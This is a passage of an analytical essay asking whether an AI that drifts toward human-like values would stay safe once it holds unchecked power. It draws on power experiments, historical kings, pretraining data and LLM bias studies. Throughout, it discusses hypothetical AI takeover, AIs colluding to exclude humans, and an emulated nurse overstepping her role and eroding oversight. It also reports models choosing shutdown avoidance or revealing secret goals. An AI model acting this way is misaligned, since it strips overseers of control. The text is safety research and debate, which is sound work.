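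Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues later used the same design with 445 business students, 177 of them leaders, in *Does power corrupt the mind?* (2019). They also measured how the leaders reasoned about moral problems, using the psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg's theory, in which the least developed reasoning is about personal gain and the most developed is about justice and everyone's welfare. Having more options made leaders behave more selfishly, as before. Having more followers made their reasoning less principled, but the evidence that this led to selfish behaviour was only suggestive.

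The follow-up only partly supports the earlier experiment. Moral reasoning did not explain the effect of extra options, which suggests that leaders with more options mostly took an opportunity. The effect of extra followers on moral reasoning is better evidence that power changes people, because the moral problems were unrelated to the payments.

Many older experiments on power are less reliable. Giurge and colleagues point out that most of them asked people to recall having power or to play a manager. Participants could guess what the researchers were looking for and act accordingly. Such studies have found, for example, that power makes people more willing to lie for their own benefit but less willing to lie for someone else's. These findings may be correct, but relying heavily on them would be unwise.

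### People whose principles hold

Thirteen high-power leaders never chose the selfish option, even though they could have taken the money anonymously, as most of the others did. If we could identify such people in advance, we might hope to train an AI to resemble them.

*Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012), which combined a survey of working adults with a laboratory experiment, found that the effect of feeling powerful depended on a person's moral identity, the degree to which being a moral person is central to how they see themselves. When they felt powerful, people with a weak moral identity acted more selfishly, while those with a strong one acted less selfishly. The paper's explanation is that feeling powerful made people with a strong moral identity more alert to the moral side of a decision and made the others less alert to it.

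On this evidence, power brings out the character people already have, and some people behave better when they have power. This is encouraging for AI alignment because it implies that an AI with a good enough character would become safer as it grew more powerful.

Bendahan and colleagues measured participants' honesty with a personality questionnaire weeks before their second study. Honest people began by making fewer selfish choices, but their honesty did not protect them from the effect of gaining power. The two findings may not conflict, since scoring well for honesty is not the same as caring about being a moral person. The studies also defined power differently, one as a feeling and the other as control over real payments. Psychologists haven't settled which trait protects people from the effects of power, though the answer would matter to anyone choosing a trustworthy ruler.

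Giurge and colleagues describe experiments by Handgraaf and others (2008) that bear directly on Hume's weak creatures. People with more power over the other player were more self-interested, but this effect diminished when the other player had no power at all. People may see someone with a little power as an opponent and someone completely helpless as a person to take care of. If an AI inherited that response, people might fare better after losing every means of resistance than while they still had some. The protection would last only while the AI continued to see humans as needing care, and the people it looked after would not control their future.

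### An heir rather than a coup leader

The discussion so far concerns an agent that has human-like motives and then gains power. Those who hope that drift would make an AI safe often imagine the reverse order, in which a misaligned AI takes over while its goals are still strange and its goals later drift toward human ones. Such an AI would already hold power when it developed human-like motives, so it would resemble someone who inherits a throne more than someone who seizes it.

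Coup leaders are mostly people who badly wanted power and were willing to do what it took to get it, so their record is weak evidence about how everyone else would behave. If an AI takes over first and becomes human-like later, that selection applies to the values it had during the takeover. Its later values might be no more ambitious than those of an ordinary person who unexpectedly inherited a throne. Holding power would still affect the AI if it had picked up the human tendencies behind those effects. It would also have every opportunity to act on wishes that people usually keep to themselves.

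If many AIs drifted toward human-like goals before the takeover, however, the ones most likely to seize power would be those with the most ambition and the fewest scruples, just as among people.

The comparison between an AI and an heir is an inference, since nobody has seen an AI take over and then change its values. Hereditary rulers do offer a partial test of how unchecked power affects people, because birth order determines who rules regardless of who wants to. Bendahan's team assigned leadership in roughly the same way.

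Leopold II, who inherited the Belgian throne in 1865, was a tolerable king at home, where he had to govern with ministers and a parliament. During his reign Belgium restricted child labour and gave many more men the vote. From 1885 he also ruled the Congo Free State as his personal possession, without a parliament, and his rule there was catastrophic. His agents forced villagers to collect rubber, took their families hostage and sent soldiers who cut off people's hands. Historians disagree about how many people died, but many estimates run into the millions.

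The missing restraints may not explain all of the difference between Leopold's rule in Belgium and in the Congo. Like many Europeans of his time, he saw the Congolese as inferior outsiders, so he might have treated them far worse than Belgians even under similar laws. He had also schemed for years to get a colony, whereas he inherited the Belgian throne.

Jigme Singye Wangchuck, who became king of Bhutan in 1972 at the age of 16, is a more hopeful case. He held nearly absolute power and gave most of it away, though many of his subjects had asked him not to. He handed day-to-day government to a council of ministers, had a constitution drafted and abdicated in 2006, and Bhutan held its first parliamentary elections in 2008. Yet in the early 1990s, under the same king, around 100,000 Nepali-speaking people ended up in refugee camps in Nepal, and most of them said the authorities had forced them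 out. A ruler can apparently be generous with power toward people he counts as his own while others lose their homes.

No human heir has been in quite the same position as an AI would be. Kings depend on soldiers, cooks and tax collectors. They grow up at court, where they learn to expect obedience, and they have brothers and cousins who might want the throne. Bhutan's kings also have to take into account India and China, which lie on either side of the country. An AI could have fewer restraints than any of these rulers, but also fewer enemies.

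Drift toward human-like goals would also not, by itself, undo what the AI had already done. If its earlier, stranger goals had led it to kill everyone, the change would come too late. If it had kept people alive but under close control, it would still have the cameras, the guards and a population used to obeying. The AI might find this system convenient to keep, even if its new goals would never have led it to build one.

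### A kind nurse at a thousand times human speed

The bad outcomes so far could be blamed on the wrong sort of person. One can rule out that explanation by imagining a decent person with the abilities of a superhuman AI. Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology for doing roughly this. In a 2008 roadmap, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom described how a machine would scan a brain in enough detail to record how its cells connect, and a computer would then run a model that behaved as the brain had. If it worked, the result would have a person's concepts, drives and behaviour, so its goals would be human.

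Suppose Ruth, a district nurse whose patients all trust her, agrees to be emulated, and her emulation runs at a thousand times normal speed. A day in the outside world is then nearly three years for her. If a colleague takes a minute to answer her question, she waits almost 17 hours. While the colleague sleeps for eight hours, Ruth lives through 11 months.

Ruth notices that a hospital is about to give a child the wrong dose. Getting anyone on the phone would take weeks of her own time, so she logs in and corrects it. Soon she is correcting hundreds of errors a day. She finds that the hospital's managers cause many of them, and she starts to send out instructions in their names. Patients do better. After a year, Ruth runs the health service, and the people who officially run it can't follow what she is doing or stop her. People have lost control of something important to them, even though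 Ruth has not become cruel or greedy, and she will notice problems outside the health service too.

Ruth's values might also drift. She lives through a thousand years in one calendar year, and nobody knows what that does to a person, because no one has lived for much more than a century. Suppose that in each decade of her life there is only a 1 per cent chance that she permanently changes into someone who would misuse her power. The chance that she is still trustworthy after a hundred decades is 0.99 to the power of 100, or about 37 per cent. So even a very steady person would probably become untrustworthy within one calendar year. Treating each decade as equally risky may be too pessimistic, because some people's characters seem to settle with age, and Ruth might become wiser.

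She could also copy herself. Carl Shulman, who has written on the social effects of brain emulation, argued in 2010 that competition would favour groups of related copies whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the group. He called these groups superorganisms and thought their close coordination might make it easier for them to override human values, though it might also help solve problems that need worldwide cooperation. Even if every copy began as Ruth, the copies that came to dominate might be those that had become most devoted to the other Ruths.

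Ruth is a decent person and knows that power tends to corrupt, so she could take precautions before the procedure. She could insist on running at normal speed most of the time, give a group of people she trusts the ability to pause her, or refuse to touch anything outside her own job. An AI that had learned good human values might do the same, which supports the hope that human-like goals would make it safe. But the precautions would have to come early, because after a few centuries of her own time, Ruth could easily persuade herself that the people with the pause button had good intentions but no longer understood the situation.

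Dearnaley would trust almost no human with the absolute power that a superintelligence might have. He thinks such a system would have to be "as moral as an angel", not just as moral as a typical person. His concern extends beyond psychopaths, because he expects even ordinary, law-abiding people to be a little less law-abiding when they are certain nobody will catch them.

He supports this partly with the record of autocrats, which is weaker evidence than it looks because most of them were not typical people to begin with. The leadership experiments are better evidence. They used ordinary students picked at random, and most of the students with the most power broke a rule they had endorsed. But those students were playing for tens of dollars, so applying the results to someone who rules the world is a large extrapolation.

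The standard is also incomplete, since even an angel might never give up control. Ruth's patients need her both to be good and to give back the passwords, and a very good person who is sure of her own judgement may find giving them back harder than a modest person would.

### Whether safety makes a ruler kinder

Some people think the violence of tyrants suggests that an AI with unchecked power might be more lenient, because tyrants direct much of their violence at possible rivals. Kim Jong Un, for example, inherited North Korea in 2011 and had his uncle, one of the most powerful men in the country, executed two years later. An AI that nobody could overthrow would have no rivals to fear, so it might be able to show mercy and allow free speech, even open mockery.

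Hobbes gives this reply some support. He listed gain, safety and reputation as the main reasons people attack one another. He thought that fear drives people to master everyone they can until they see no power left that could endanger them. An AI that had reached that point would have no reason to fight for its safety. Many rulers who now seem bloodthirsty might have settled down if they had ever felt secure.

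But Hobbes also wrote of people who enjoy their own power and pursue conquest further than their security requires. Safety doesn't satisfy a wish for glory, nor does it satisfy a wish for gain unless the agent feels it has enough.

People disagree about how many humans would ever be satisfied with what they have. In an online debate about Cohen and Hutter's claim that human imitators would be safe, one participant said that a random person given 10 million dollars would not take great risks to turn it into 10 trillion. They would invest it sensibly and enjoy life with their family. Another participant thought this confused what people want with what they dare to try. If the 10 trillion came without risk, he would be surprised if fewer than one person in ten wanted it, even without everyone else's consent. Both were guessing, but the second was right to separate desire from daring, because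 caution explains much of human moderation. An AI that already had unchecked power would have little reason to be cautious.

Fear can make rulers better as well as worse. King John of England agreed to Magna Carta in 1215 because armed barons had captured London, and he tried to get out of it as soon as he could. Governments have extended the vote when they feared revolution, and have listened to parliaments when they needed taxes. A perfectly secure ruler would have less reason to kill opponents, but also less reason to make concessions to them. The overall effect of security would depend on what else the ruler wanted. A secure AI with Ruth's affection for her patients could be much gentler than a frightened one, but a secure AI that cared nothing for people would just have one less reason to restrain itself.

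### Whether several AIs would hold one another back

If no single AI were far ahead of the others, each would have to take the others into account. The equality that Hobbes described among people would then exist among AIs. This reply is important because AI companies already run many systems, and new technology has usually spread before its inventor could conquer the world with it. AIs of similar strength would have good reasons to agree on property, contracts and perhaps courts.

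Hobbes compared kings to gladiators, with their weapons pointed and their eyes fixed on one another. He thought their subjects escaped the misery of a war of all against all because the kings' forts and armies protected the subjects' work. A king also gains from protecting that work, since his subjects grow his food, pay his taxes and serve in his army. AIs that could do all their own work would gain much less from protecting human work.

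The Berlin Conference of 1884–85 illustrates the problem. The European governments there were rivals of roughly similar strength, and they wanted to avoid fighting one another over Africa. They agreed on rules about trade, river traffic and how a country should announce a new claim to the coast. No African ruler took part. The rules helped keep peace among the Europeans while they divided up Africans' land.

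AIs might still choose to protect humans because of the precedent. Any AI could itself fall behind, and a general rule against robbing the weak would then protect it. But it might do better with a narrower rule. Suppose every AI could gain 5 units by taking what humans have, and each has a 10 per cent chance of falling behind. If an AI that fell behind would lose 100 units without a rule to protect it, its expected loss is 10.

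| Rule the AIs agree on | Expected result for each AI |
|---|---|
| No protection for anyone | 5 − 10 = −5 |
| Protection for all weaker parties, including humans | 0 |
| Protection for weaker AIs only | +5 |

All the AIs prefer a general rule to no rule, but they most prefer one that excludes humans. The precedent protects humans only if the AIs can't reliably distinguish humans from AIs or can't trust one another to keep to that distinction. The distinction might be hard to make in a world with emulated people like Ruth, or with businesses that humans and AIs own together. A rule that has already excluded one weak group might also make the weakest AIs wonder whether they would be next.

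Better protection would come from an AI that cared about humans and was strong enough that the other AIs needed its agreement. It wouldn't have to be the strongest, as long as the others would lose more by fighting it than by leaving people alone. Human history has some examples of this too. For years, missionaries, journalists and a few British officials collected evidence of what Leopold's agents were doing in the Congo, and pressure from abroad helped to persuade the Belgian parliament to take the territory from him in 1908. The worst of the killing stopped, but the Congolese lived under Belgian colonial rule for another 52 years.

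## Whose values human writing passes on to a language model

How an AI would use unchecked power depends on which human motives it has. A language model gets its first version of these motives from its pretraining text, which includes writing by nurses, swindlers, priests and kings. Anyone who expects an AI to drift toward human-like goals therefore needs to say which humans they mean.

A base model can continue a nurse's diary as readily as a dictator's speech, so it has no single value profile, or fixed balance of care, status, loyalty and self-interest. Pretraining favours a profile, even the most common one in the training text, only by making the model more likely to write like someone who has it. How much more likely depends on the text the model is continuing.

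### A weighted mixture of speakers

Suppose a base model receives only the words "I think we should". Almost anybody could have written them, so the model's prediction of the next word will be roughly a blend of what many kinds of speaker would say, with more common kinds counting for more. Those starting weights are the pretraining prior. If the text continues "move the patient in bed four", the model gives more weight to nurses and less to sailors.

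For a value profile *v* and a context *x*, the rule is:

weight of *v* given *x* ∝ prior weight of *v* × probability of *x* under *v*

The symbol ∝ means "is proportional to". To get the new weights, you multiply the two numbers for each profile, then divide each result by the total so that the weights add to 1. This is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating beliefs given evidence.

Training examples can shift the weights in much the same way. Marks and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained to use archaic names for birds. It then answered unrelated questions as if it were living in the nineteenth century, for example giving the number of US states as 38. Hardly anybody uses those bird names today, so they are strong evidence of a speaker from the past. Training on them also gave the model other beliefs such a speaker would hold, and it could pass on the speaker's values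 too.

In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2025) tested the rule on personas such as a psychopath and a narcissist. They asked a small open-weight model whether various statements were things it would say. Before each question, they showed it up to 128 other questions with the answers that one of these personas would give. A few examples hardly changed the model's answers. With more examples, the answers changed quickly and then levelled off. A formula based on Bayes' rule closely matched the model's answer probabilities, with an average correlation of 0.98 on data the team had not used to fit it.

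An invented example shows why the change is so sudden. If a personality starts with a weight of 1 in 1,000, and each example is twice as likely under it as under everything else, its weight is only 3 per cent after five examples, but 51 per cent after ten and 97 per cent after fifteen. Real models change more slowly, because each example counts for less than the one before, but a personality that is very rare in the prior can still become dominant.

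The close fit is less decisive than it sounds, because the formula has adjustable parameters and compares one personality with everything else rather than weighing a whole population. Bigelow and colleagues also used post-trained models, so their results don't show any base model's prior.

More controlled evidence comes from artificial tasks in which researchers can calculate the correct blend of predictions. In *In-Context Learning Is Provably Bayesian Inference* (2025), a model with enough pretraining matched that blend almost exactly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, explains that pretraining produces a shortcut that gives approximately the same answers without listing the possible speakers and working through Bayes' rule. The shortcut works well on familiar kinds of problem but carries over the assumptions of the pretraining mixture. Real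 control over the planet would be an unfamiliar problem, because nobody who contributed to the text has ever had it.

### Where the picture may fail

The weights describe what a model is likely to write. They don't show that it holds any speaker's values as its own.

Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the assistant character explains, and they set out a range of views. At one end, the model is like a computer's operating system running a simulation, and any goals belong to the character inside it. At the other end, the model is an alien creature that wears the assistant as a mask and could take it off. If so, we could learn a good deal about the mask from human writing but very little about the creature. Another possibility is that a human-like character plays the assistant, as an actor might, and has goals that differ from the assistant's.

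Even if the model has no goals apart from those of the character it plays, the character's values might not determine how it behaves later, because the model could be continuing a story in which the character changes. In the television series *Breaking Bad*, a mild chemistry teacher becomes a ruthless drug producer. A model that had learned this sort of plot could write an assistant who was sincerely helpful for a long time and then became corrupt without ever having planned to. This is a particular worry for an AI in power, since few novels are about rulers who govern sensibly to the end.

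A reader of their essay doubted that the theory makes real predictions. In one experiment, researchers trained a model to write computer code with security holes, and the model began to express a wish to harm people. Marks and colleagues explain this change by saying that such code is evidence of a malicious author. The reader replied that most insecure code comes from bad programmers who mean no harm, so the formula should give these programmers a large prior weight and the model should have become careless rather than evil. The reader added that if the model had stayed harmless, people would have counted that as a success for the theory too.

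One co-author replied that the training examples didn't look like ordinary mistakes. Somebody asked for help, and the answer included a security hole for no apparent reason, which suggested malice or sarcasm more than inexperience. The reader had seen programmers do such things every day and was not persuaded, but admitted that the old bird names were harder to explain away. They disagree about how likely each kind of author would be to write these examples, which nobody had estimated beforehand. Until someone does, people can easily make the formula fit any result.

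Further training could also change the speakers themselves, not just their weights. *AI 2027*, a fictional scenario, describes an assistant that developers train hard on long, difficult tasks. The assistant keeps the word "honest" but gradually changes what it means, so that honesty no longer gets in the way of finishing a job. After enough of this training, the assistant might not resemble any speaker in the pretraining text. The formula could not predict such a result, because it only divides weight among existing profiles.

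### What the training text contains

The leading AI companies don't publish the make-up of their training text, so the best figures come from open research models. The pretraining mix for *Olmo 3* (2025) has 5.9 trillion tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Web pages supply 76.1 per cent of the tokens, academic documents 13.6 per cent, computer code 6.9 per cent and pages about mathematics 2.6 per cent. Academics are a tiny part of humanity, but their documents supply about one token in seven.

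"Web pages" is a broad category. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) gives a finer breakdown of a much smaller mix, of about 60 billion tokens, which its researchers put together for an experiment:

| Source | Share of tokens |
|---|---|
| General web pages | 40.2% |
| Wikipedia and related pages | 13.4% |
| Reddit | 11.9% |
| Instructions with answers | 9.6% |
| News | 8.8% |
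| Books | 8.1% |
| Mathematics pages and academic papers | 7.7% |

Reddit, a single discussion site, contributes more than all the books. Other developers will have chosen different shares, so the exact figures matter less than the fact that people chose them.

Developers also discard most of what they collect. For Olmo 3, they used 3.15 billion of 9.67 billion web documents. The web pages used for its predecessor, OLMo 2, were the 10 per cent of a larger collection that an automatic classifier rated highest for quality, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). The DataComp-LM research project trained that classifier to favour text resembling answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things simply. This gives extra weight to people who explain things clearly. Such a classifier doesn't measure kindness directly, so it could keep a well-written defence of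 slavery and drop a clumsy but loving message to a grieving friend.

Language narrows the selection further. English was the language of 49.5 per cent of websites in August 2026, followed by Spanish at 6.0 per cent and German at 5.9 per cent, according to W3Techs' *Historical trends in the usage statistics of content languages for websites* (2026). Only about one person in five speaks English, including as a second language. Common Crawl, a non-profit whose copies of the web are a starting point for many training sets, accepts that English is over-represented. Since December 2024 it has asked speakers of other languages to suggest pages.

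At the other extreme, 122 languages each made up less than 0.1 per cent of the pages in one of its 2026 crawls. Keenable's *About 1.7 billion people speak a language that gets less than 0.1%* estimates how many people speak these languages, but it found speaker numbers for only seven of them, so the total is very rough.

A web page's country of origin is harder to identify than its language. Common Crawl can assign an address ending in .de or .jp to a region, but not one ending in .com or .net. English pages come from Lagos, Delhi and Manila as well as London and New York. The figures show that the text greatly over-represents some languages, but not exactly whose customs and values it over-represents as a result.

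### How writers differ from people

Even a perfect copy of everything written in every language would be a poor sample of humanity, because some people write far more than others. Imagine a village of 100 adults where ninety never publish anything, nine write one page a year each, and one writes 200 pages a year on a blog. The blogger produces 96 per cent of the village's text. If the blog is about a feud with the parish council, a model trained on that text will learn a lot about grudges and almost nothing about how the ninety who published nothing got along with their neighbours.

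Writers also choose what to reveal about themselves, and those who write under their own names usually try to look good. A landlord who evicts a family may say he had no alternative, and a company that dismisses half its staff may thank them for their dedication. Anonymous writers risk less damage to their reputations, so they may be more candid or just nastier.

A model trained on human writing might learn an improved version of us, because writing contains much more moral argument than most people's lives do. Few people spend the day discussing justice, but it is a constant subject of sermons, constitutions, court judgments, advice columns and children's stories. Cosmos Institute adds that small remarks count too. A Reddit post that calls taxes dumb contains no moral philosophy, but millions of such posts show a model what people praise and blame, and how others respond.

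But writing also overrepresents the worst of human life. Newspapers report murders and leave out most people's uneventful days, and many novels have villains. Governments pay people to write propaganda against other countries, and nobody pays for an equal amount of writing in favor of leaving them alone. Social media is full of boasting. Much ordinary decency goes unrecorded because people rarely write about waiting their turn or returning a borrowed ladder.

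A writer's values can differ from those of the people in the text. A reporter who describes a murder usually disapproves of it, so a model learns from the article both how murderers behave and that murder is wrong. Crime reports and most novels therefore spread bad values less than their subject matter suggests. Propaganda and boasting are worse because the writer endorses the attitude expressed. But a model can imitate either the murderer or the reporter, and its training text includes plenty of detail about both.

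There is some evidence that base models learn what people do as well as what they profess. Cosmos Institute reports a March 2026 comparison of base models with their post-trained versions, using thousands of human decisions in strategic games. When players met repeatedly and could reward or punish one another, the base models predicted people's choices better, by nearly ten to one. The post-trained models did better in games that people played only once, where human choices are closer to textbook theory. If drift undid post-training, the model might recover more of the human habit of repaying favours and injuries. That habit would be less useful to people if they could no longer repay the model in either way.

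Nobody has measured whether the flattering or the unflattering distortions are larger overall. Such a measurement might not be very useful, because a model playing a particular character draws on some parts of human writing more than others.

### When a small part of the text matters most

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested how much text about AI affects a model that plays an AI. They use the term "alignment prior" for the range of good and bad behaviour a base model draws from when it plays a given persona. They trained several small models from scratch, varying only the text about AI, and told each one that it was an AI assistant. They then gave the models thousands of imaginary situations, each with a safe option and a misaligned one, such as avoiding shutdown or gaining resources.

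Two of the models had extra documents, about 1 per cent of their text, in which AIs behaved badly or well in situations like those in the test. Tice and colleagues held back a second set of questions that these documents did not cover. The models chose the misaligned option this often:

| Pretraining text | Questions the documents covered | Other questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
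| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned option half the time, so the 45 per cent for ordinary text is weak evidence that training on web text makes AIs misbehave. The extra bad examples also made no difference on the other questions. The good examples had a large effect on both sets, and much of that effect remained after post-training. When Tice and colleagues then told the models to be helpful, harmless and honest, the model with good examples chose the misaligned option 9 per cent of the time, compared with 34 per cent for the one with ordinary text.

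These were small models choosing between written options, which is easier than behaving well when something is at stake. But the experiment shows that a little text about one kind of character can greatly change how a model plays that character, even though it would barely affect the average values of the corpus. Removing the discussion of AI was a much bigger intervention, since the team's filter flagged 9.3 per cent of the pretraining text, including stories about other sinister non-human minds.

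Some of the characters a model has read about are not human. Marks and colleagues wrote the beginning of a private thought for Claude Opus 4, in which it reminded itself not to reveal its secret goal. The model continued the thought by naming the goal as making paperclips. They think it extremely implausible that post-training had encouraged this, and expect that the model drew on familiar stories about dangerous AI. Human writing can therefore pass on goals that no human has, so a model that drifts toward what it has read may not drift toward human-like goals.

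### A worked example of a model as ruler

A simple calculation shows how much a model's behaviour could change when it is in power. Suppose its prior gives 70 per cent of the weight to decent speakers, 25 per cent to those who mainly want status and 5 per cent to those who exploit others. It must then continue the words of a ruler whom nobody can remove. Suppose the probability of this context is 1 per cent given a decent speaker, 3 per cent given a status-driven one and 15 per cent given an exploitative one.

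| Profile | Prior weight | Probability of the context | Product | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decent | 70% | 1% | 0.0070 | 32% |
| Status-driven | 25% | 3% | 0.0075 | 34% |
| Exploitative | 5% | 15% | 0.0075 | 34% |

The products add up to 0.0220, and dividing each by this total gives the last column. The share of speakers who exploit others rises from one in twenty to about one in three, without any further training of the model. The average profile therefore does not determine how the model continues when it writes as a ruler.

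The model would normally write a ruler who fits one profile rather than an equal mix of the three, because once the ruler has ordered an arrest or pardoned an enemy, those words become part of the context and make one profile more likely than the others. If the model wrote the speech a hundred times, about 34 versions would have an exploitative ruler.

All the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the 15 per cent figure. If the context were only 3 per cent likely under the exploitative profile, the new weights would be about 44, 47 and 9 per cent. The true figure would reflect both the kind of people who gain power and the kind writers like to portray as rulers. A model could learn an unfair stereotype as easily as an accurate one, so the figure would not be a measure of how rulers actually behave.

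More context can also reverse the change. Suppose the ruler in the first calculation gives up an emergency power on the day he promised, and that the chance of his doing so is 50 per cent if he is decent, 20 per cent if he is status-driven and 5 per cent if he is exploitative. The weights become about 65, 28 and 7 per cent, close to where they started. A record of keeping promises could therefore help to keep such a model decent, at least while the record remained in the context.

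### Four things drift could approach

An AI that drifted toward human-like goals could end up with different values depending partly on where it started. Another reader of Marks and colleagues' essay suggested that further training tends to move a model toward characters that are both common in its training text and close to the one it already plays. If so, a polite assistant and a ruthless trading program might drift toward different values even if they had the same base model.

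A model might drift toward the values of the average writer, a blend of everyone's values weighted by how much text each person contributed. This blend might be milder than most people's values, because the loyalties of patriots on opposite sides of a war would partly cancel out, while the dislike of pain that nearly all writers share would remain. But it would still include some self-interest, desire for status and indifference to outsiders, and it would lean toward the opinions of people who write a lot in English. A model with these values would probably be tolerable if it had no more power than an ordinary person. If it had unchecked power, its moderate concern for people might or might not be enough for it to leave them free, depending on its other goals and whether those could ever be fully met.

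Drift could instead lead to the most common character. In the invented example this is a decent person, but only because all decent people are counted as one type. If you split the decent 70 per cent into seven equal types, such as devout villagers and liberal city-dwellers, each makes up only 10 per cent, and the status-driven type becomes the most common at 25 per cent. Even if the most common character is a decent private citizen, most of the text about that character describes someone with neighbours, an employer and a police force, so it gives little guidance on what the same person would do without them.

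People would be safest if an AI drifted toward the ideals that humans profess, but some of those ideals are dangerous too. Writers have argued for consent, human rights and limits on power, and they have praised people who gave power up. The Romans told of Cincinnatus, who left his farm to rule as dictator in an emergency and went back to it when the danger had passed. An AI with that ideal might return control to humans. But people have also sincerely professed that rulers should save souls by force, or, like Plato, that the wise should govern everyone else. An AI that held these ideals and sincerely wanted to do good could become a devoted guardian that never let people decide anything important. The ideals would be human-compatible only if the AI's respect for people's freedom outweighed its desire to improve them.

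The most dangerous of the four is the profile associated with great power in human writing. It includes some admirable figures, such as Marcus Aurelius, but also many conquerors, tyrants and jealous gods. An AI might pay particular attention to powerful machines, which in fiction include HAL 9000 and the Terminator. Researchers once trained a model to answer like the good Terminator of the second film. Telling it that the year was 1984, when the first film is set, was enough to make it behave like the evil one.

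An AI that had already taken over would constantly encounter such details, because every report and petition it read would be addressed to it as a ruler. This weakens the comparison with an heir who never sought the throne. Text about rulers describes both heirs and usurpers, so a model could learn to associate power with ruthlessness however it had gained power itself. Before a takeover, developers could weaken that association by adding stories about powerful AIs that give control back, as Tice and colleagues did with stories about well-behaved AIs. After a takeover, the AI would choose the training text for its successors.

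## Human traits found in tests of language models

The training text shows which human values a model could have learned, but researchers have to test the model to find out which of them affect its behaviour. Base models and post-trained models give quite different results, and both matter for the hope that an AI would drift toward human-like goals. Tests of post-trained models show roughly what today's assistants are like, while tests of base models hint at what might come back if drift wore away the effects of post-training.

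### Group bias in generated text

To measure group bias, Hu and colleagues had 77 models continue sentences that began with "We are" or "They are". They collected 2,000 sentences per model, and a separate program classified each one as positive, neutral or negative. One model continued "We are" with "a group of talented young people", while another continued "They are" with an obscene insult.

Most of the 56 models that could continue a sentence from just "We are" or "They are" were base models. Across the 56, the odds of a positive sentence were 93 per cent higher after "We are" than after "They are", and the odds of a negative one were 115 per cent higher after "They are". If half of the "they" sentences were positive, for example, about 66 per cent of the "we" sentences would be. The team ran the same analysis on human writing from four pretraining datasets and found corresponding differences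 of 68 and 70 per cent. Most of the models had a bias that was not statistically different from the human average.

Post-trained models showed less bias, and several showed none that was statistically significant. Part of the difference may come from the test, because the team gave chat models a random sentence from the web as context to avoid the repetitive answers they tend to give to a bare "We are". Comparisons within model families still suggest that post-training reduces bias. Training models to follow instructions reduced their hostility toward "them" but not their warmth toward "us", while training them on people's preferences between answers tended to reduce both.

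Hu and colleagues also found some of the bias in a large collection of real conversations with ChatGPT. When ChatGPT wrote about "us" rather than "them", the odds of a positive sentence were 71 per cent higher. When it wrote about "them", the odds of a negative sentence were 40 per cent higher. For the people talking to it, the figures were 117 and 120 per cent.

Further training can change the bias greatly. Hu and colleagues trained several small models, most of them base models, on posts by American Republicans and Democrats. The difference between "we" and "they" sentences rose from 86 to 361 per cent for positive sentences and from 83 to 550 per cent for negative ones. When the team first removed the positive "we" sentences and the negative "they" sentences from the posts, a small GPT-2 model ended up about as biased as before the training, or less. An AI whose values drifted through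 further training could therefore become much more or much less tribal than its base model, depending on the training text.

Later work on base models suggests that developers couldn't simply remove the bias. In *Localized, unstable, and entangled*, Prama, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) searched two GPT-2 models and two Llama models for the internal connections that contribute most to it. These connections were few and mostly in the middle and later layers, but they changed when the team trained the models further, even on the works of Shakespeare. Disrupting them reduced the bias more than disrupting random ones, but it also made the models considerably worse at ordinary language tasks. Prama and colleagues warn that such patterns in a model's output don't mean that it has a social identity.

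A model can also know about a human bias without sharing it. According to *Language Models Predict Empathy Gaps Between Social In-groups and Out-groups* (2025), Llama-3.1-8B models predict stronger emotions when the person feeling them and the person perceiving them share a race, nationality or religion. A model that favoured no group could make the same predictions if it understood people well.

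### How well models predict what people do

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) made a much broader comparison with humans in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. They assembled a dataset, Psych-201, of nearly 26 million responses from about 208,000 people in hundreds of psychology experiments. The model reads a transcript of one person's session and predicts each response. In one experiment, people decide whether "seaplane" and "bunkpunk" are English words.

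If the model assigns the person's actual response a probability of *p*, its score for that response is −ln *p*, so a lower score is better. A probability of 80 per cent scores 0.22, and 50 per cent scores 0.69. The best model, the base version of Qwen2.5-72B, averaged 1.557, equivalent to a probability of about 21 per cent. This is better than it may sound because many tasks have more than two possible responses.

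In the Qwen, Llama and Olmo families, the base model predicted people better than its post-trained version did in almost every comparison. The average gap was 0.11 standard deviations for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for those trained to reason step by step. These gaps are small, but they have grown. For instruction-following Qwen models, the gap rose from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept improving.

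The gap was widest in experiments on language and reasoning. Binz and colleagues suggest that human reasoning relies on shortcuts that lead to mistakes, and that base models learn these mistakes while post-training replaces them with correct answers. In such tasks, a model may be less human-like just because it makes fewer errors. Post-training doesn't have to widen the gap. Centaur, which researchers had fine-tuned on human choices, improved by 0.28 standard deviations on experiments it had not seen.

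*Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Gao and others in which larger base models matched recorded human brain responses better than smaller ones did, but instruction-following models matched them no better than base models of the same size.

These results support part of the hope, since a model that lost its post-training would probably behave a little more like a person, but they don't show which person it would resemble. Binz and colleagues told the models each participant's age, nationality, education and questionnaire results where available, and this hardly improved the predictions for that individual. The tests also measure only how well a model predicts people. Even if it were very good at guessing which words they know and which gambles they take, we would learn almost nothing about whether it cared if they starved.

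### Favouritism when giving has a cost

Writing warmly about "us" is also different from giving "us" more. In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested how 18 post-trained models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, shared points. In the main version, eight agents belonged to two groups with arbitrary names such as Blue and Gold. For ten rounds, each agent divided ten points between a member of its own group and a member of the other, and kept a log of what it gave and received. Chen then gave every agent a series of single decisions, changing one thing at a time, such as whether the agent could see the log.

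In earlier experiments of this kind with language models, as in Tajfel's with schoolboys, favouring one's own group cost the person or model nothing. Chen compared that arrangement with one in which agents could keep points for themselves. Favouritism here is the number of points an agent gives to its own group's member minus the number it gives to the other group's. The results for some of the models were:

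| Model | Group label alone, giving is free | Group label alone, giving has a cost | Extra effect of ten rounds together, giving has a cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 4.9 | 1.6 | 4.8 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.6 | 2.3 | 7.8 |
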